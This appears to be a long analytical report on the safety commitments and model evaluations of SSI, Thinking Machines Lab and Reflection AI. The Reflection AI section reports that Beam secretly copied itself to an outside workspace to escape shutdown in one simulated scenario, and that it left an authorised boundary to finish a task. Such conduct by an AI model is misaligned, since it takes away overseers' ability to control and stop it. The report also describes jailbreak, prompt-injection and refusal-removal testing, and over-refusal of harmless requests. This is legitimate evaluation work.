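In September 2024, Reuters asked Sutskever how SSI would decide what was safe (*Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, 2024). He replied that working out the right steps and tests would take a lot of research, and that he had no definitive answers yet. He also left open whether SSI would release an AI as smart as a person before it had a superintelligence. Three months earlier, he had told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until its first product was ready, but he told Reuters that it was difficult to offer a definitive plan and that the decision might not be SSI's alone.

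He came closest to a checkable promise when Reuters asked about sharing research. He said SSI would keep its main work private, like other AI companies, but he hoped it would open-source some of its safety work: "Perhaps not all of it, but certainly some." SSI had published none by late November 2026, but it hasn't broken its word, because he set no date and said the release would depend on "certain factors".

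### Sutskever's interview with Dwarkesh Patel

The fullest public account of SSI's plans is a November 2025 podcast interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published with a transcript as *Ilya Sutskever*. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence without releasing weaker systems first, Sutskever answered "Maybe."

He could see the case for it, because a company that waits until it is ready to sell products avoids the "rat race" and the difficult trade-offs that come with it. But he said the plan might change for two reasons. Superintelligence might take a long time to build (he guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people), and he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it.

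Sutskever added that even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, it would still release its system gradually, and only the starting point would differ. He compared the system to an extremely bright 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Releasing it would therefore involve a period of trial and error.

This makes it harder to know what a safety test before release would prove, because the system may later learn dangerous skills on the job. Patel raised the related problem that copies of one model working in every part of the economy could pool what they learned, making the model superintelligent without anyone redesigning it. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, but didn't say how SSI would keep track of such a model's abilities. A safety framework for such a model would need tests that continued after release and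 a rule for when to stop the learning.

Sutskever said he had changed his mind over the previous year about showing AI to the public. He now put more weight on releasing AI step by step and in advance, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful future systems will be. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. This is an argument against SSI's own silence, which he is best placed to end, but he hedged about whether it would change the company's plans and didn't promise to release anything.

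He also expected fiercely competing AI companies to start working together on safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done in a small way, and to become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful. He expected governments and the public to want to act too. He thought the companies would eventually settle on similar strategies. They would need to find some way to talk to each other, and they would all want the first real superintelligence to care about people or about sentient life in general. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it, and said it would be nice to have "some kind of agreement or something".

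Parts of that forecast seem accurate a year later. Rival companies signed three joint pledges in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to set a shared ceiling on their systems' intelligence and raise it only once the right safeguards are in place. This is close to the cap Sutskever had in mind, but he was predicting what the industry would do and never said that SSI would sign anything.

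Patel also pressed Sutskever on what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever said the main difference was its technical approach. He had what he considered promising ideas about how AI systems generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations, and he wanted to find out whether they were right. This research may prove very valuable for safety, but it doesn't commit SSI to any particular test, outside check or limit on its own conduct.

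### A new chief executive, Nvidia and a rumoured model

Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left on 29 June 2025 and joined Meta. SSI's *Updates* (2025) reproduces the message Sutskever sent to staff and investors on 3 July, announcing that he was taking over and that Levy would be president. He wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," and didn't mention any change to how the company handled safety.

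Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy Safe Superintelligence while the company was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, and that he had refused. His refusal is some evidence that the founding statement was sincere. A sale would probably have ended the plan to build one product away from the market, and Sutskever turned down a great deal of money to keep the plan going.

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia also invested an undisclosed amount in SSI, which Globes put at about $5 billion. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

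The announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) describes SSI's aim as "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence" and repeats the line about one goal and one product, eight months after Sutskever said "Maybe". It contains no safety framework or promise of outside testing.

Nvidia agreed to the deal after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. So SSI can show its work to outsiders without publishing it, when it has a strong enough reason. It could presumably do the same for a government testing body or an independent safety evaluator. It may already have done so in private, but it hasn't said so.

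Rumours of a first model followed within weeks. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release a model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to what would be the year's most important model. He didn't name it, but his firm has invested in SSI, and many people concluded that he meant SSI's model. Globes reported that, according to some experts, people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, and that it could update its own parameters as it read a document.

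No launch followed. If the rumours about private testing were true, SSI let outsiders use a new kind of model without publishing anything about its risks. But nobody seems to have confirmed them, so it would be wrong to hold them against the company.

*What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, records that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding. FutureSearch found only funding rounds, leadership changes and computing deals on SSI's updates page. A safety framework would have been the first substantial document SSI had published. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gave a 3% chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of the year.

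### Should SSI explain itself before it releases anything?

SSI may have very little to report. Most safety documents describe particular models, and SSI may not yet have one that could do serious harm. Sutskever told Patel that SSI was "squarely" a research company, and in July 2026 it was still waiting for the hardware to try its ideas at scale. A company that expects to build something quite unlike today's models might also choose the wrong thresholds if it set them now.

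The founding statement's plan to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem" also makes it difficult for SSI to publish its safety research without giving competitors its main idea. Sutskever thinks AI systems are hard to align partly because they generalise unreliably, so in his view better generalisation would make a system both safer and more capable. He told Patel he couldn't discuss generalisation in detail.

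These are good reasons for not publishing test results or technical papers, but they don't explain why SSI has no framework. A framework needn't reveal anything about how SSI trains its models. It could list which abilities SSI will test for and how often, who can order a halt, and what outside review has to happen first. Magic published one while it was a small startup. If SSI later found that its thresholds were wrong, it could change them and explain why, as the Seoul text allows.

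A model can also be dangerous before release, because someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could act in ways its developers didn't intend during training. Much of the Seoul text deals with this stage. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* summarises the duty to assess risks (clause I) as covering "every stage of the entire AI lifecycle", and the clauses on thresholds, safeguards and halting (II to IV) also apply during development. Clause III's protection for unreleased weights is especially relevant to SSI, because any weights it has are unreleased. The clauses on funding safety work and assigning responsibility for it (V and VI) don't depend on a release either.

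SSI's plan makes an early account more important than for most companies. When a developer releases a series of products, outsiders can test each one and get some idea of how careful the developer is, but SSI intends to skip most or all of that series. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have a model on a par with the leading ones around June 2030 without having shown the public anything before then. In that case, people would have to judge SSI's safety by leaks and its founders' reputations, and laws that apply only once a company puts a model on the market might not help them.

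SSI had a stronger case for holding off on a framework before July 2026, when a small group testing ideas on modest hardware could reasonably say that one was premature. SSI has now raised about $8 billion by FutureSearch's count and says its research is ready for ten times the computing power. It could publish a framework before it starts training on the new machines, while its thresholds could still affect what it builds.

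## What has Thinking Machines Lab published about safety?

Thinking Machines Lab made three safety promises in its launch statement, reported on 18 February 2025 in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025). It said it would keep a "high safety bar" by preventing misuse of its released models while giving users as much freedom as possible. It promised to share its methods for building safe AI with the industry. It also said it would help outside researchers work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) by sharing code, datasets and model specs (documents describing how a model should behave).

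Data Phoenix's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* listed much the same promises in its report on the launch, so the company didn't add them later. The promises take up one paragraph of a statement that is mostly about making AI easier to understand and customise, and none has a deadline.

### Help for outside researchers

The promise to help outside researchers is the easiest to check. About a month after launching Tinker, its service for customising models, the company offered academics free credits, including $250 for each student in a class that used the service (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*). At the end of July 2026 it said it would "shortly" launch grants for safety research, and did so on 24 August. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on open-weight models. The suggested topics include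 safety training that survives attempts to remove it, and better estimates of what a determined attacker could do with a model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) makes the offer less generous by requiring recipients to get the company's written approval before publishing any work that uses its materials or mentions it. That would cover nearly any study of the company's models on Tinker, so the company could block a paper showing that one of them is dangerous. The company encourages recipients to publish and may only want to protect its name and trade secrets, but the terms don't limit its reasons for refusing. Researchers who dislike this can download the company's open models and study them without a grant.

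In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Thinking Machines Lab promises not to sue people who report security flaws in its systems in good faith, though it pays no rewards. The policy excludes safety problems with the models themselves, for which the company gives only a separate email address.

Thinking Machines Lab seems not to have published its model spec. In *Inkling*, the launch post for its first model, the company wrote that it had trained the model to "an internal spec of safe model behavior", and the word "internal" suggests that the public hasn't seen the spec. At least one outside tester did check the model against a spec.

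### The rule for releasing weights

Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. It explained its approach the next day in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Because the company published this approach after its first two releases, it is partly a defence of decisions already made.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that open weights spread expertise beyond a few labs and let people inspect and change a developer's choices. But it accepts that attackers can also use open weights, and that nobody can reverse a release. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company asks whether society would be safer if everyone could download a model with such skills, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately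 is unsafe. It says the safety of a release depends on both the model and how well defenders have prepared for it.

At each step, the company says, a developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It describes several kinds of access that could come before open weights:

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders | Use the model online before the public can | Find and patch weaknesses before attackers can exploit them |
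| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the inside of the model | Learn how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become |
| The public | Use the model while the company monitors it | Reveal patterns of misuse |
| Anyone | Download the weights | Let people own, run and change the model |

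The company may skip stages, and a model doesn't have to reach the last one. A model too risky to open today may become safe to open later if defences improve.

Tinker provides hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model to their own data while the company keeps the weights. This is riskier than ordinary online access because customers can train away some of the model's safeguards, but the company can still watch for misuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines Lab says this captures most of the benefits of openness. It has a commercial reason to think so because it sells the service, but hosted fine-tuning is safer than letting customers download the weights.

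The company also wants to find out whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. It suspects that much of this knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which developers could remove from the training data. It cites early experiments in which such filtering lowered models' scores on dangerous tasks without harming unrelated abilities. The approach suits open-weight models because an attacker would have to train the missing knowledge into the model, which is harder than removing its refusals. It would probably help less against hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. The company calls this an open research question and doesn't claim to have solved it for Inkling.

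### How the company tested Inkling

Before release, the company asked whether Inkling and Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Reflection AI also uses this test of marginal risk.

Its internal tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of models that operate software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, across 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Thinking Machines Lab reported that the results in all three were similar to those of other open-weight models.

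Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke Thinking Machines' model spec. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and the four kinds of weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage, or recognising when it was being tested.

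The company reported all four sets of results in one sentence, saying that the testers did not find abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models "or, where relevant," did not find its safeguards meaningfully weaker. Readers can't tell from this which tester found what, or how close any result was. Still, the company named the testers and their subjects, which is much more than Mistral did for Medium 3.

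For the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its weapons and cyber tests on them. This test is the most useful one for an open-weight release because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them in the same way. The altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

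However, training a model to stop refusing only reveals abilities it already has. A well-funded attacker could also train it on examples of working cyberattacks or on specialist biology, and Thinking Machines Lab doesn't say that it tried this. In its August grants post, the company said the effect of an attacker's time, data and effort was poorly understood and listed it as a question for researchers. The company said it was trying to measure "worst-case capabilities", but the study supports a narrower conclusion.

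### The figures in the model cards

The safety figures in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) are refusal scores from two public benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which covers weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0% on harmful requests and 95.9% on harmless look-alikes. A higher score on the look-alikes means fewer unnecessary refusals. On StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests, it scored 98.6%. The model card gives no scores for the weapons, cyber or loss-of-control tests.

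The company wrote that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards on FORTRESS of any open-weight model in its comparison. That was true, but the lead over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was only 0.4 percentage points. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) included an open-weight model missing from the first comparison, MiniMax's M2.7, which scored 86.3% on the harmful requests. (It also refused more of the harmless ones.)

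Inkling-Small scored 71.6% on the harmful requests, lower than Inkling, although it was slightly better at coding. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in mid-July that the company would release the model's weights after testing. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) said the company had given the preview version two more weeks of training on coding tasks. As with Mistral's Large 4, it is unclear whether the outside testers examined the version that people can now download.

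Thinking Machines Lab wrote that refusals are not a "durable safeguard" in an open-weight model. Yet its model cards give safety figures only for refusals, and summarize what the models could do without refusals in words alone. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, wrote that the first card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

The capability scores in the same card offer some support for the company's conclusion that Inkling added little risk. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 82.7% on Terminal Bench, a test of using a computer's command line, while Inkling scored 63.8%. GLM 5.2 also did better on both of the card's software engineering tests. These are not tests of hacking, but they make it plausible that an attacker already had better options. The conclusion is therefore probably right, though the company hasn't published enough for anyone to confirm it.

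### How far the post is from a safety framework

Thinking Machines Lab calls the July post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". Compared with the Seoul text, the post covers testing fairly well but says little about when the company would have to stop.

| What the Seoul text asks for | What Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessment of severe risks (clause I) | A description of its tests, with most results in words |
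| Risk thresholds (clause II) | No fixed thresholds, only a comparison with existing open models |
| Measures to reduce risk (clause III) | Staged access, help for defenders and research on data filtering |
| A promise to halt if the measures fail (clause IV) | A statement that it may keep weights closed, with no conditions that would require it to |
| Assigned responsibility (clause VI) | No named person or body that decides on a release |
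| An explanation of outsiders' role (clause VIII) | The names of four testers and what each examined |

The comparison with existing models acts as a kind of moving threshold. Whenever another developer releases a more dangerous open model, Thinking Machines Lab can release an equally dangerous one and still say that it adds no material risk. The argument for this is good, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equivalent. But every open-weight developer can reason the same way. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow a great deal without any company thinking that it has added much.

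The comparison also fails once a company has the most capable open model, because no equivalent exists. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that its approach will need to change as its models near the frontier. It lists the questions it still has to answer, including what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what should pause a release. It promised a more detailed framework covering tests, criteria for access and "stop conditions", but gave no date.

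The company had probably not published that framework by 6 December 2026. When it announced its next model on 5 November, it still referred readers to the July post for its approach.

### The rule in use: Inkling 2

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes the first release after the company published its rule. The company made the model available on Tinker with closed weights and said it planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming finished.

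The company followed its rule in one important respect by keeping control of the weights while the testers worked. But it named a week for the release before it had all the results, which suggests it expected the model to pass. It also let Tinker customers fine-tune the model before the outside tests were complete. The July post allows for monitored public access at this stage, but it discusses early fine-tuning mainly as something for vetted defenders. Without published criteria, it's hard to say how strictly the company applied its rule.

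Inkling 2 Small also needed more careful testing than its predecessors. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on a general index of ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. It would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines Lab released the weights. The company could still make the marginal-risk argument, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat Inkling 2 Small on most of the coding tests the company published. But the argument now depended more on Chinese developers having released a stronger model first.

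Later that month the company released an open model that is far easier to run. On 21 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that it worked on a laptop. The compressed version of the original Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which few individuals have at home. A small model may be less dangerous because it can do less, but many more people can use it privately. In July, Thinking Machines Lab had named accessibility as one of the things that could make a model riskier, but had not said how large a change should pause a release. It had still not published an answer four months later, when it released the laptop model.

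### What the usage policy can enforce

Thinking Machines Lab also tries to control misuse through its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 15 July 2026. The policy applies to anyone who downloads or uses the weights, including modified versions. Its many prohibited uses include helping to make weapons capable of causing mass casualties, attacking critical infrastructure and producing child sexual abuse material. It also forbids disabling the model's safeguards for such purposes.

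The company can enforce these rules on Tinker by monitoring and closing accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's computer. The policy describes no way of detecting misuse there and sets no specific penalty. The company could perhaps sue a business that openly broke the rules, but it would first have to find out, and the risk of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious attack.

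The licence makes the company's usage policy even harder to enforce. Inkling was released under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model and doesn't list any banned uses. Someone has already posted an independent copy of the weights, *Inkling*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the same licence. People who download that copy may never see the usage policy, and it's uncertain whether a court would hold them to it.

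So the company cannot fully keep its launch promise to prevent misuse of released models when the weights are open. The main protection it controls is the decision whether to release a model, so the missing stop conditions matter a great deal.

### Its status on shared pledges

Thinking Machines Lab is not known to have signed any of the shared pledges, from the Seoul commitments to the Dumfries House Principles. It could still meet most of the Seoul terms if its promised framework included thresholds and a commitment to halt.

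The EU code has become more relevant to the company since it launched Inkling. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), it gives 15 July 2026 as the date it put the model on the EU market. The company trained Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for Mistral's Large 4, that would take:

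6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

That is just above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but the estimate is too rough to be conclusive. An overestimate of about a tenth would mean Inkling is below the threshold, but the estimate also leaves out the later stages of training, which would add to the total. If Inkling is above the threshold, signing the code would have given the company a ready-made way to show compliance.

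Thinking Machines' legally required training summary is a point in its favour. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026) gave it about 87% for transparency and 81% for usefulness, far above Mistral's summary for Ministral 3, even though Mistral had signed the EU code and Thinking Machines hadn't.

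## What does Reflection AI's safety framework require?

In October 2025, a year before it released an open model, Reflection AI said it was "investing in evaluations to assess capabilities and risks before release". The statement appeared in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, the post in which it announced $2 billion of funding. The company didn't say what result would stop a release. It also argued that openness helps safety because independent researchers can find risks that a closed company might miss or hide.

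The company then wrote its Open Safety Framework and used it to assess Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and other work with software tools. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*.

Outside evaluators examined Beam before its release, so Reflection AI seems to have kept its promise to test first. But its full technical report on Beam is dated November 2026, so people could probably download the model before they could read the detailed results, though a shorter safety report may have come out earlier.

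### What counts as "Limited" risk

Reflection AI says in *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advert for its safety team, that it has published the framework. The technical report on Beam applies the framework but doesn't reproduce it, so the rules below are reconstructed from the ratings and the company's reasons for them.

The framework rates a model on four severe risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. A "Limited" rating means that, compared with similar open-weight models, the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats people face. Reflection AI says Beam had to meet this threshold.

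The only other rating in the Beam report is "Critical". For cyberattacks, it means that the model contributes decisively to a catastrophic attack or to a broad weakening of defences, and that attackers couldn't have got the same help from an open model already released or from a frontier model without robust safeguards. For loss of control, a model may be Critical if its operators can no longer reliably assess, observe, steer or stop it.

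The framework may have a rating for models in the wide gap between "no material shift" and "decisive", but the Beam report doesn't mention one.

To reach a rating, the company considers test results, the findings of outside evaluators and what it calls broader societal factors. These include practical obstacles to misuse, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, and how easily people can get a similar model elsewhere. The company doesn't say how much weight it gives each factor.

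Stelling and colleagues scored every developer they assessed below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The word "material" in Reflection AI's framework has the same weakness. The company could make it testable by stating in advance how far a model would have to outscore its rivals, and on which tests, to lose a Limited rating.

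It is also unclear who makes the final decision about releases. In an earlier advert, for a safety lead, Reflection AI made that person responsible for checking that every release met the lab's risk thresholds. In the newer advert, it gives safety staff a similar duty and asks for people willing to make high-stakes decisions about releases. Reflection AI doesn't say in either advert who can overrule the safety staff.

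The Beam report doesn't say what would happen to a model rated above Limited either. The newer advert mentions programmes to give vetted security teams access to defensive tools and, over time, to more capable models. This could be an alternative to open release, but the advert doesn't say that a higher rating would require it.

Most published frameworks are clearer on these points. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, which predates Beam, covered accountability, and eight set conditions for halting development. The full text of Reflection AI's framework may do both, but the Beam report explains an actual release decision without naming who made it or what would have changed it.

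### How Beam got its four ratings

Reflection AI rated Beam Limited in every category.

| Risk | Main evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Four knowledge tests, two design tasks, a refusal test and a trial with 20 people | Twelve open-weight models, and Kimi K3 alone in the trial | Between first and eighth on knowledge, eleventh on both design tasks, second on refusals |
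| Chemical weapons | 408 multiple-choice questions and simulated attacks by an outside firm | Other open-weight models, on the questions | 62.4% correct, where the models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2% |
| Loss of control | Tests of how well others can monitor and evaluate Beam, and 16 simulated chances to evade control | GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling and other open-weight models | No resistance to shutdown, but unauthorised copying in one scenario |
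| Cyberattacks | 50 private hacking challenges | Other open-weight models | Ahead of the Western open models, behind the leading Chinese ones |

The evidence on biology is the most extensive. Beam scored 61%, the highest of thirteen models, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about pathogens that biosecurity experts had chosen for their potential use as weapons. All thirteen beat the median score of expert biologists, which was below 31% on questions in their own specialities. Beam led the next model, GLM-5.2, by about 0.3 percentage points, or one answer out of 300, as each model answered 100 questions three times.

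A model that correctly answers questions about pathogens may still be unable to help someone use that information, so the company also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody did any laboratory work, and a specialist graded the plans.

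The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant and concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

Even that conclusion is too strong for such a small trial. If a model could substantially help one novice in ten, a group of ten would include none of those novices about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The Kimi user with 56 points is also hard to reconcile with the claim that neither model helps. The trial is useful evidence that Beam doesn't help most novices much, but it can't rule out that Beam helps a few a lot.

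Beam's refusals may also have lowered its score in the trial. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 and most of the other models refused fewer than 36%. Someone who downloads Beam can train it to stop refusing, but the safety chapter of the Beam report describes no test of a version altered this way. This is probably the biggest gap in Reflection AI's evidence, because the company's ratings are supposed to cover what people can do with weights they control. Thinking Machines Lab ran such a test on Inkling.

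The gap matters less for some of the other biology results. Beam refused fewer than 5% of questions on a test of advanced biology, and excluding them raised its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. It almost never refused on the two design tasks but still ranked eleventh.

Reflection AI seems to have made limited use of data filtering, the more durable protection that Thinking Machines Lab is studying. It says it kept material such as exploit code out of Beam's training data, but its general filters dealt mainly with personal data, sexual content and duplicates. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models. Beam therefore seems to rely mostly on refusals to prevent biological misuse.

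The chemical weapons rating is based on much less evidence. Reflection AI's own test used multiple-choice questions related to chemical weapons, taken from a public collection that excludes the most sensitive material. Beam scored towards the low end. The company ran no practical tasks and no trial with people, so it knows less about whether Beam could help someone in practice.

### Hacking and loss of control

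Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supplied the 50 hacking challenges. Reflection AI ran them and counted a challenge as solved only when the model recovered a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges but didn't solve the one expert challenge.

Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam missed more than a third of them despite doing so well on the hard ones, so something other than skill may have held it back. It may have refused some tasks, or had trouble with the software that Reflection AI used to run it. The company said that this software wasn't tuned for security work and that better software could raise the score materially.

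Irregular evaluated Beam separately. The model succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the type, but completed none of the longer operations. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled people limited help with narrow tasks but didn't materially change the cyber threat. This is good support for the Limited rating because Irregular is an outside specialist and its finding doesn't depend on how other models did.

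To assess the risk of loss of control, Reflection AI asked whether people could monitor Beam, evaluate it and intervene in its actions. A second AI model reading Beam's written reasoning could detect several kinds of bad behaviour about as well as it could for GLM-5.3-Flash, and sometimes better. Beam rarely mentioned that it was being tested, except when someone was obviously trying to get round its safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. But the company pointed out that Beam could recognise a test without saying so.

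The more worrying result came from simulated jobs in which Beam could weaken the controls on itself. Reflection AI ran each of 16 scenarios 20 times. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight of its work. But in one scenario, when it discovered that it would be shut down before it could finish its job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could continue. It didn't disclose this, and in its reasoning it typically acknowledged beforehand that the copying was against the rules.

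Reflection AI reported a violation rate of 0.3 for the group of three scenarios that includes this one. All the violations came from this scenario, so Beam probably copied itself in most runs of it. The company called its rates "low", which is fair for the average across all the scenarios but misleading for this one.

Reflection AI argued that Beam was trying to complete its task, not to survive, and that several other models scored zero only because they failed to detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. These points help explain the result, but they don't make the behaviour safe, because someone running a model needs it to respect limits even when it has a good reason to finish a job.

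Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found something similar. Beam stayed inside the authorised area in all five runs when it could complete a hacking exercise there, and left in four out of five when leaving was the only way to finish. These tests are small and artificial, and a Limited rating may still be right, because Beam hasn't shown that it could defeat real controls. But the results suggest that Beam is more likely to cross a boundary when it can't finish a task otherwise.

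A live test might show whether this happens outside simulations. Andon Labs, which studies AI systems that run businesses, has put Beam in charge of a vending business in Reflection AI's New York office, with spending caps and human approval for bank transfers. Reflection AI said it interpreted its simulations alongside evidence from live deployment. However, the vending business was still running, and the Beam report gives no results from it.

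### What the refusal figures leave out

Reflection AI reported that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Redirecting means offering other help, such as advice on preventing harm. The figures come from the company's own Iris Safety Evaluations, which include 1,500 human-written conversations on 15 types of harm. In about half of these conversations, the user tries to get around the safeguards.

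Beam had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests of any open-weight model in the comparison. It refused 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of requests with an ambiguous or innocent-sounding purpose. Its weakest category was biological weapons, at 83.3%. Some of the failures may have been harmless, because the scoring counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, even one that leaves out the dangerous details.

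This caution also led Beam to turn away about one in eight clearly harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But it refused or redirected only 3.4% of a sample of 100,000 everyday prompts, a rate similar to that of other open models.

Reflection AI partly chose the balance between the two figures. It trained one version of the model for safety and another for capability, then trained Beam to learn from both. During that last stage, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms, while answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The company also used the Iris tests to track safety throughout training, so Beam may do better on them than on unfamiliar requests.

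The 88.9% figure doesn't measure how much Beam's answers would help an attacker, or what Beam could do if someone removed its refusals. It also covers only conversation. In simulations where Beam could use tools and a malicious user pressed it for many turns, it went along with the harmful goal 14.5% of the time. Inkling did so 37% of the time, but five of the Chinese models did so less often than Beam.

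Gray Swan tested Beam against a more determined attacker, an automated system that made up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal and adapted as it went. Individual attempts rarely succeeded. Over repeated attempts, the system got a harmful answer in fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons, but in most of those on cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content.

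A low success rate per attempt gives little protection when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). A company that hosts a model might notice the first hundred failures and close the account, but nobody would notice them on a downloaded copy.

Gray Swan also tested whether instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files could hijack Beam. It again found at least one working attack for most scenarios. Reflection AI's own, simpler test used one fixed attack, which succeeded about 3% of the time against Beam and 43% against Inkling. People from two other firms, Handshake and Mercor, spent 1,500 hours trying to break Beam's safeguards, and Reflection AI used the failures they found to train Beam further.

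### Risks without a rating, and pledges without a signature

The framework's four categories cover less than the four compulsory risks in the EU Code of Practice. Reflection AI splits chemical and biological weapons into two categories, and it does not rate radiological and nuclear weapons or harmful manipulation of people, all of which the EU code includes.

Manipulation is the more important omission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the sample framework that METR based on the EU code both include it as a risk category. An open-weight model is well suited to covert propaganda because its developer can't see what people generate with it. Gray Swan tested Beam on ten mass-persuasion scenarios, and influence operations were among the areas where persistent attacks usually worked. Reflection AI had no manipulation rating that this evidence of a weakness could affect.

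Leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons is easier to defend, because the main obstacle for most attackers is getting the material. Beam also refused or redirected 87.8% of harmful requests about these weapons. Under the newer job advert, safety staff would run tests for both missing risks and use the results in the framework's ratings, so Reflection AI may add these risks for its next model.

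As of 6 December 2026, Reflection AI was not known to have signed any of the shared pledges, though the known list of signatories to the Dumfries House Principles may be incomplete.

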